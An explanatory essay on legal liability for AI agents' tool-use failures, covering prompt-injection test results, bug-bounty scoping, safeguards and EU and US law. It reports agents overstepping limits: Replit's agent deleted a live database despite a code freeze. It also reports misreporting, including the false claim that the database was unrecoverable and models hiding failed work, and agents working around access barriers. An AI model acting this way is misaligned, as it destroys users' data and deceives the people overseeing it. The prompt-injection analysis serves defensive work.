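Tool use can fail in several ways. The model may call the wrong function, or call the right one with a wrong argument, such as one that restores an old backup over newer data. It may take a destructive step that nobody requested. It may report success when the work failed, so the user doesn't look for the damage while it is still easy to repair. It may also follow an instruction planted in an email or web page, an attack called prompt injection.

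Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, its chance of completing 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would have to get each step right about 99.9 percent of the time. Real agents often do better than this because they can notice a failed step and try again. But trying again can't undo some errors, such as sending a customer list to the wrong address.

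If only two of the 50 steps are irreversible, the chance of an irreversible mistake at the same error rate is about 2 percent. A company can therefore prevent most of the lasting harm by checking those two steps, even if the agent remains unreliable at the other 48.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a test in simulated workplaces with email, sales and project management software. The testers made the instructions ambiguous and the permissions complicated, but every task had a safe solution. They ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a written set of rules for when to stop and get the user's approval. The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

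| Share of tests with an unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The tests were deliberately hard, so the rates do not show how often this behavior occurs in ordinary use. But a customer who lets Astra make purchases could cite the 4.3 percent rate as proof that OpenAI foresaw unauthorized purchases.

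OpenAI also found that, on coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, Sol misrepresented its work about four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra did. In another test, Sol looked for a way around barriers such as access-denied messages in 64 percent of trials and Astra in 19 percent, mostly in low-stakes situations and without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. A written instruction to keep out is therefore a weaker safeguard than a technical control that blocks access.

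The disclosed rates for prompt injection depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's own test, Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect attacks, which are hidden in material the model reads, and Sol resisted 96.23 percent. On a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded against Astra 8.5 percent of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that figures like OpenAI's count successful attempts in a test environment and are not the probability of a real breach.

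Anthropic reports a similar spread in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. An automated attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 9.26 percent of its attempts, and at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's detection tools on, those figures fell to 2.05 percent and 18 scenarios. Anthropic points out that real attackers rarely know their target so well or get 200 attempts at it. It also warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security.

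Anthropic could truthfully advertise either 0.1 percent or 9.26 percent. A customer who sees only the lower figure may expect far more protection against a determined attacker than the product gives, so a useful warning needs to include the test conditions. The figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgraded version in November.

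A claimant might also use a comparison in the Fable card. Without the detection tools, the same automated attacker succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 in 0.3 percent of attempts, about a thirtieth of the rate for Fable. Anthropic could answer that Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier Claude models, so the result may depend on how closely each model resembles them. It could also answer that Fable can do harder work, but that would not help much if the customer had bought an agent to summarize an inbox.

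Repeated attempts make an attack more likely to succeed. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed every time in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface without safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 98 percent after 20. Attacks probably fail on every attempt in some situations and succeed quickly in others. A developer that publishes such results knows where its model is weak and can restrict its use there.

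### Can anyone remove the gap?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it very possible that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated." Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the problem with the older one of SQL injection, in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by using queries that mark the outsider's text as data. Language models have no such division, because they receive the user's request and the contents of an email as one sequence of text and predict what comes next.

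The agency published this view on December 8, 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. It advised security teams to focus on limiting the harm an injection can do, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

The NCSC's view gives a developer good evidence that no reasonable alternative design would have made the model immune, but poor evidence that the product as a whole was reasonable. If nobody can stop the model from sometimes following instructions in a stranger's email, the developer has a strong reason not to let it send money unsupervised after reading email.

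The programmer Simon Willison (2025) rejects the argument that partial protection is good enough. He notes that databases would be unsafe if the standard fix for command injection worked only 99 percent of the time, and he thinks it reasonable to want a fix that always works when applied correctly. A 1 percent failure rate is more serious when an attacker can keep trying or can reach many users with one message. A single attack attempt succeeds against Fable 5.1 about 0.1 percent of the time, so a malicious message that a million agents read could succeed about a thousand times.

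Under the risk-utility test, however, the same unfixed security weakness can be acceptable in an agent that drafts replies for a person to read but unacceptable in one that pays invoices.

### Vulnerability or expected behavior?

Security teams have to decide whether a reported weakness is a vulnerability. If they decide it is, the company usually fixes it, may list it in a public catalog and may pay the finder under a bug-bounty program. If the company considers the behavior expected, the finder isn't paid and customers may not get a fix.

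Microsoft has treated some findings about its Copilot assistants as vulnerabilities and declined to treat others that way. In June 2025, it disclosed a critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot after the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could get the assistant to reveal a customer's internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it had affected no customers. In January 2026, the news site BleepingComputer reported that Microsoft had declined to treat four other findings about Copilot as vulnerabilities. John Russell, the engineer who reported them, disagreed. Some of the findings involved getting Copilot to reveal its hidden instructions. Microsoft said the findings did not meet its published criteria, which consider whether someone has crossed a security boundary.

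A security boundary separates what a person may see or change from what belongs to someone else. Google makes a similar distinction in the bounty program for AI products it announced in October 2025. The program pays for reports of attacks that alter a victim's account or leak private data, but it excludes attempts to make a model produce forbidden text. This is a sensible use of a security team's limited time, since getting a chatbot to write something odd may not hurt anyone.

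The criterion works badly for accidents. An agent that deletes its own user's files has crossed no boundary, because the user gave it access to them. A security team could correctly close a report of the deletion as out of scope even if the product's design is unsafe.

A court doesn't have to accept a company's description of the behavior as either a vulnerability or expected. If the company records it as a vulnerability, it has come close to admitting that the product fell short of its own security requirements. If it calls the behavior expected, it can't easily claim later that the harm was a surprise, and its lawyers would have to defend the behavior as a reasonable design choice. They may be able to do so if the security team wrote down its reasons.

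### The Replit deletion

The best-known destructive mistake by an agent happened in July 2025, when Replit's coding agent deleted an application's live database. The agent writes and runs programs from requests in ordinary language. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for founders of software companies, was on his ninth day of building the application with it. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

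Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, which barred the agent from changing anything without his permission. He had repeated the order several times, partly in capital letters. The agent ran the destructive command anyway, then produced a message saying it had "panicked" when a query returned no data. That message is weak evidence of the cause because it is also generated text. The agent also told him, falsely, that he could not restore the database. He recovered the data himself with Replit's rollback function.

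Replit does not appear to have warned users specifically that the agent might delete live data during a freeze. But Lemkin knew from experience that the agent was unreliable, and had been posting for days about unrequested changes and invented data. In a lawsuit, Replit could have argued that he knew the risk and should have kept important records elsewhere. He could have replied that Replit sold the agent to non-programmers and that the product had no way to enforce the freeze he had ordered.

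Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible." Within days, the company began automatically separating development databases, where the agent works, from the live ones that customers use. It also promised better recovery from backups and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes without making them.

Replit could have separated test data from live data before the accident. Professional programmers have done this for decades, and it did not require Replit to retrain a model or invent anything. The main drawback was that beginners would have to learn how to move changes between two databases before publishing an application. Federal courts would generally not let a claimant use Replit's later change to prove a defect, but evidence of ordinary programming practice would serve nearly as well.

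Lemkin got his data back and Masad offered him a refund, so there was little left to sue over. Others have been less fortunate. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, reports that in April an agent in the coding tool Cursor destroyed a company's database in nine seconds. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 treated a live database as a test one and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data, and Antipov blames the unrestricted permissions the developer had given the agent.

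Reports of AI agents causing damage keep appearing. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an allegation against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent with access to a production server. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells data security products, and its count does not give a failure rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed safely in the same period.

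These incidents are still evidence of foreseeability. A maker could perhaps have called an accidental deletion surprising in early 2025, but could hardly do so in late 2026. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat even unexpected conduct by an AI system as foreseeable and as a sign of inadequate safeguards. He advises companies to document their risk controls.

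### Safeguards outside the model

The simplest safeguard is to give the agent fewer permissions. An agent that analyzes sales can work with a copy of the database, or with a password that allows reading but not deleting. The database enforces the limit, so it holds even if the model makes a mistake or follows a stranger's instructions. Restricting permissions takes time to set up and prevents the agent from doing some tasks.

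Customers often choose the model's permissions, so the maker can argue that the customer caused the harm. The argument is stronger if the product started with narrow access and the customer deliberately widened it. If the product requests full access during installation, or works badly without it, the maker can easily foresee that customers will grant it.

Confirmation steps require a person to approve the model's request before the action is carried out. In OpenAI's test, the confirmation policy cut Sol's rate of destructive actions from 2.9 percent to zero and its unauthorized transactions by about four fifths. It made much less difference to Astra, which had fewer failures to prevent. OpenAI already supplies the policy by default, but it relies on the model to follow it. If the payment software itself required confirmation, a person would still have to approve the payment even when the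 model ignored its instructions.

People also approve requests without reading them. Suppose an agent asks for approval 100 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user sees a harmful request about once every ten days and by then approves requests out of habit. If the agent asks only before it deletes something, makes a payment or sends something outside the company, the user may see five requests a day and has a better chance of noticing a harmful one.

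Anthropic's automated detection tools check incoming material for planted instructions, and in Claude Code's default mode a classifier blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both. Like any content filter, each check has a threshold and will miss some cases, so the checks reduce the need for narrow permissions but don't eliminate it.

Backups limit the harm when an agent deletes data, but they help little if the agent can delete them too. They also don't help when the agent makes a payment or discloses private data, which no one can reliably undo.

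A more ambitious approach is to separate trusted instructions from untrusted material. Researchers from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed a system that does this, called CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025). One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the untrusted emails or documents and extracts the information the program needs. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against security rules. An email can supply an address, for example, but it cannot add a step to the program.

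On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with provable security, while an undefended system completed 84 percent. CaMeL also processed nearly three times as much text, which makes each task more expensive. Someone has to write its security rules, and it does not prevent a misleading document from producing a misleading summary.

Giving up 7 percentage points for this protection seems clearly worthwhile for an agent that pays bills, but probably not for one that only reads public web pages. A claimant would also have to show that CaMeL was practical when the maker sold the product, and a research prototype from 2025 is weaker evidence of that than a commercial product with the same design.

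Later research has strengthened the case for safeguards of this kind. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses with attacks adapted to each one, and the attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. Many of those defenses relied on training the model or filtering its input. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend designing agents so that once the model has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action.

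Meta turned a similar idea into a rule of thumb in October 2025. Under its "Rule of Two," an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted material, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with outsiders. A court could apply this rule without understanding the model. The rule is not a legal standard, and an agent with only two of the abilities can still make an expensive mistake. But a maker that allowed all three without human approval would have to explain why.

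### Why few of these cases reach a product-liability court

The economic-loss rule generally prevents a buyer from using product liability law to recover purely financial losses. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the operators of four oil tankers sued over defective turbines that had damaged only themselves. The US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer in a commercial relationship has no duty under negligence or strict liability to prevent a product from damaging itself. It reasoned that businesses can divide that risk through contracts and warranties. *East River* was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule.

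The rule makes an exception for damage to other property, so the outcome depends largely on whether a database counts as property. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that losing data and the use of a computer system was physical damage under the policy. A federal appeals court held in *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003) that data and software were not tangible property. A company whose agent deleted its customer records could cite the first case by analogy, but the maker would cite the second. The maker might add that the company bought the agent to work on the database, so losing the database was a foreseeable commercial risk that the contract should cover.

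The contract usually favors the maker. Software contracts commonly exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. With such a cap, a business that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400 for a deletion that cost it $300,000. Most states apply the Uniform Commercial Code to sales of goods, and some courts apply it to software. Under the code, excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable, but excluding damages for commercial losses is not.

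People outside the contract have not agreed to any cap on liability, but the economic-loss rule can still defeat their claims. In *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the Supreme Court of California held that local businesses could not recover income lost when a leak drove residents away, because the businesses had suffered no injury or property damage. A supplier that loses sales after another company's AI agent cancels its orders would face the same objection.

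European law leaves a similar gap, because the new product liability directive excludes data used for professional purposes. A company in Lemkin's position would have to rely on its contract or national negligence law. A case is most likely to succeed on either continent if an agent's action injures someone, for example by changing a patient's prescription.

### Duties under the Cyber Resilience Act

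The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies even if no one has been injured. It covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including any cloud functions they need to work. It probably applies to a coding agent that customers install, but not to a chatbot that people use only through a website.

Since September 11, 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notification within 72. Most other duties begin on December 11, 2027. Products will then need to have secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they are sold, and manufacturers will normally have to deal with new vulnerabilities for at least five years. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

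The Act defines a vulnerability by whether a cyber threat can exploit it, so a company cannot avoid the definition by excluding prompt injection from its bounty program. Read literally, the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities might therefore keep every tool-using model off the market. Regulators are more likely to treat the ban as depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment, which the Act also mentions, and to ask whether the company limited what a successful injection could do. The Act separately requires products to protect data against changes the user has not authorized, which could arguably cover an agent that deletes a database during a freeze, even without an attacker.

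A breach could also help an injured consumer by triggering the product liability directive's presumption of defect, which applies if the requirement was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

### Proposals for liability without a defect

Several US proposals, none of which is law, would focus on what the agent did rather than on the product's design. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The draft CLAIM Act would clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm, according to Wu. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, to give companies more reason to prevent attacks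 by rogue agents.

If a developer is liable because its model took an unintended action, a claimant does not have to find a better design or obtain the developer's internal tests. This is fairest to outsiders, who did not choose the agent, set its permissions or read its system card. It would also cover damage a model does to someone else's systems during testing, before the sale at which product liability normally begins. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing after an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Difficult hacking exercises played a central part in that incident.

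The argument against such a rule is that it could make the developer pay for decisions it did not control. If a customer gives an agent full access to a live database against the developer's advice, the customer may be the one who could have prevented the harm most easily. A statute could address this by dividing responsibility according to who set the permissions. It would also have to define an "unintended" action, which is difficult when the user's instructions were vague, and specify whether it covers financial losses, which are most of the harm that agents have caused so far.

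Europe is having a similar debate. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps left by the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. One is how to assign responsibility among the companies that contribute to one AI system. With an agent, these companies may be the model's developer, the company that built the product around it and the business that connected it to a database. That business may never see the developer's system card.
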